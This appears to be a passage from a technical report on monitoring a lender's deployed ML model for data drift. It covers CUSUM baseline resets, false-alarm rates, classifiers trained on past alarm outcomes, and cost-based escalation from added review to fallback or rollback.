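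Replacing the baseline makes sense only if the change is lasting and the lender has good reason to think it is harmless. *A CUSUM approach to the detection of copy-number neutral loss of heterozygosity* (2017) restarts the chart at the estimated change point and uses the distribution after the change as the new baseline. This works for its genetic data because they switch between two states with known models. The lender has only seven days of data from the new state. Their mean has a standard error of 0.38 daily standard deviations, and an error of that size would cut the chart's ARL from 465 days to about 65. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) also warns that estimates based on the few observations since the last reset can vary a lot. The seven days are a biased sample too, because an alarm is more likely when the scores happen to run high. Collecting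 two or three months of new data while the old chart keeps running would be much safer.

A new baseline can hide drift that hasn't finished. If the lender's mean confidence falls by 0.02 a year and the lender replaces the baseline after every alarm, it gets about five alarms a year, each after a drop of less than 0.004. Repeated alarms in the same direction suggest real drift, since four false alarms in a row would all point the same way only one time in eight. The lender could also require labels for any further replacement once the total distance from the original calibration set exceeds, say, 0.01.

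An ARL guarantee applies anew after each restart, so with a correct baseline the expected wait for a false alarm is as long as before. A lifetime limit on the probability of a false alarm covers only one run unless the owner divides it among several. Ten real changes, each followed by a restart, make eleven runs. If the runs are independent and each has a 5% limit, the chance of at least one false alarm could be up to 43%.

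### Learning from earlier alarms

An owner who records how each alarm turned out can use that record to judge later alarms. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express (2025) consider a company that once used labels to check whether its data had drifted but can no longer afford to. They run four label-free tests on the old data and train a classifier to predict the recorded verdict from the test results.

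With 170 simulated past cases, a small neural network classified 71.4% of new cases correctly, compared with 57.5% for the best single test. However, twelve of the thirteen test scenarios contained drift, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have scored 92%. The network had a false alarm rate of 9% on unchanged cases, compared with 4% for the single test. A logistic regression with a 5% false alarm rate still reached 67.8%, so most of the gain probably does not come from raising alarms more readily.

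The lender would rather predict whether an alarm indicates harm than whether the data have drifted. The same approach could work if the recorded verdict for each alarm were whether it indicated harm, but at five alarms a year, the lender would need 34 years to collect 170 cases. Companies that monitor hundreds of models could collect them sooner.

### Matching the response to the evidence

After an alarm, the lender can issue a warning and investigate, have underwriters review more of the model's decisions, fall back on an older model or on people, or withdraw the model. The stronger responses prevent more harm if the model is failing but waste more if it isn't, which is the main argument for requiring stronger evidence before using them.

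Suppose a failing model costs the lender \$30,000 a week. Added review costs \$2,000 and prevents half of that loss, while a fallback costs \$10,000 and prevents nine-tenths. Suppose one in five alarms without a data fault reflects a real drop in accuracy. A labelled check with $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\beta = 10\%$ multiplies the odds of a real drop by $0.90/0.05 = 18$ if it detects a drop, and by $0.10/0.95 \approx 0.11$ if it doesn't. The last three columns give the expected weekly cost.

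| Evidence | Chance of a real loss | Carry on | Added review | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm alone | 20% | \$6,000 | \$5,000 | \$10,600 |
| Alarm, and the labels show a fall | 82% | \$24,500 | \$14,300 | \$12,500 |
| Alarm, but the labels show no fall | 2.6% | \$800 | \$2,400 | \$10,100 |

The alarm alone justifies added review, and the lender should use the labels to decide whether to go further or return to normal. Withdrawing the model makes sense if neither a repair nor retraining fixes a persistent loss. If a failing model did ten times as much damage, the fallback would be the cheapest choice based on the alarm alone, so the lender should use it first and investigate afterwards.

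Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, implement this cautious order in software. Their controller labels a random sample of recent inputs and calculates an upper bound on the current error. The model may keep answering only while the bound is at most 20%. Otherwise the controller hands inputs to a fallback and schedules a rollback or retraining, with a minimum wait between such steps. With 10 mistakes in 100 labels, even a simple one-time 95% bound is about 22%, so the controller would stop a model with an acceptable error rate because there were too few labels to confirm it.

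On a stream of tissue slides from different hospitals, a monitor that only raised alarms had 46 safety violations. The controller without its labelled check had seven, and the full controller had none. Most of the improvement therefore came from responding to alarms at all. Adding the check removed the remaining seven violations and raised the total cost from 18.7 to 24.6 units, where retraining counts as 12 units and recalibration as 0.2.

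Solozobov proposes escalating responses for lending and fraud models: more manual review, a more conservative policy, a committee review, and finally full rollback. He didn't test these responses, and his severity measure, which rises with the number of monitors past their thresholds, shows how such escalation can go wrong. On the Lending Club loans, with no fault injected, it jumped from "low" in 2010 to "critical" in 2011 and stayed there through 2018. The jump came when the confidence monitor crossed its threshold, as the feature and entropy monitors already had. With two classes, entropy is a function of confidence, so the measure partly counted the same evidence twice. A lender following it would have spent eight years at the highest alert level without learning whether the model's accuracy had fallen.

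Solozobov also reports that the payment company Adyen runs "ghost" models in the background and watches for disagreement with the live one, and that Stripe uses payment disputes as an early sign of trouble. The US banking guidance SR 11-7 requires banks to compare a model's outputs with actual outcomes, but doesn't specify what to do while the outcomes are still missing.

The response has to suit the cause as well as the evidence. Rolling back helps if a new model version caused the problem, but not if the applicants have changed, since the older version wasn't trained on this year's applicants either. Retraining can help with new applicants, but if the cause is a broken join, it fits the model to broken data, and the model may need retraining again once someone repairs the join.
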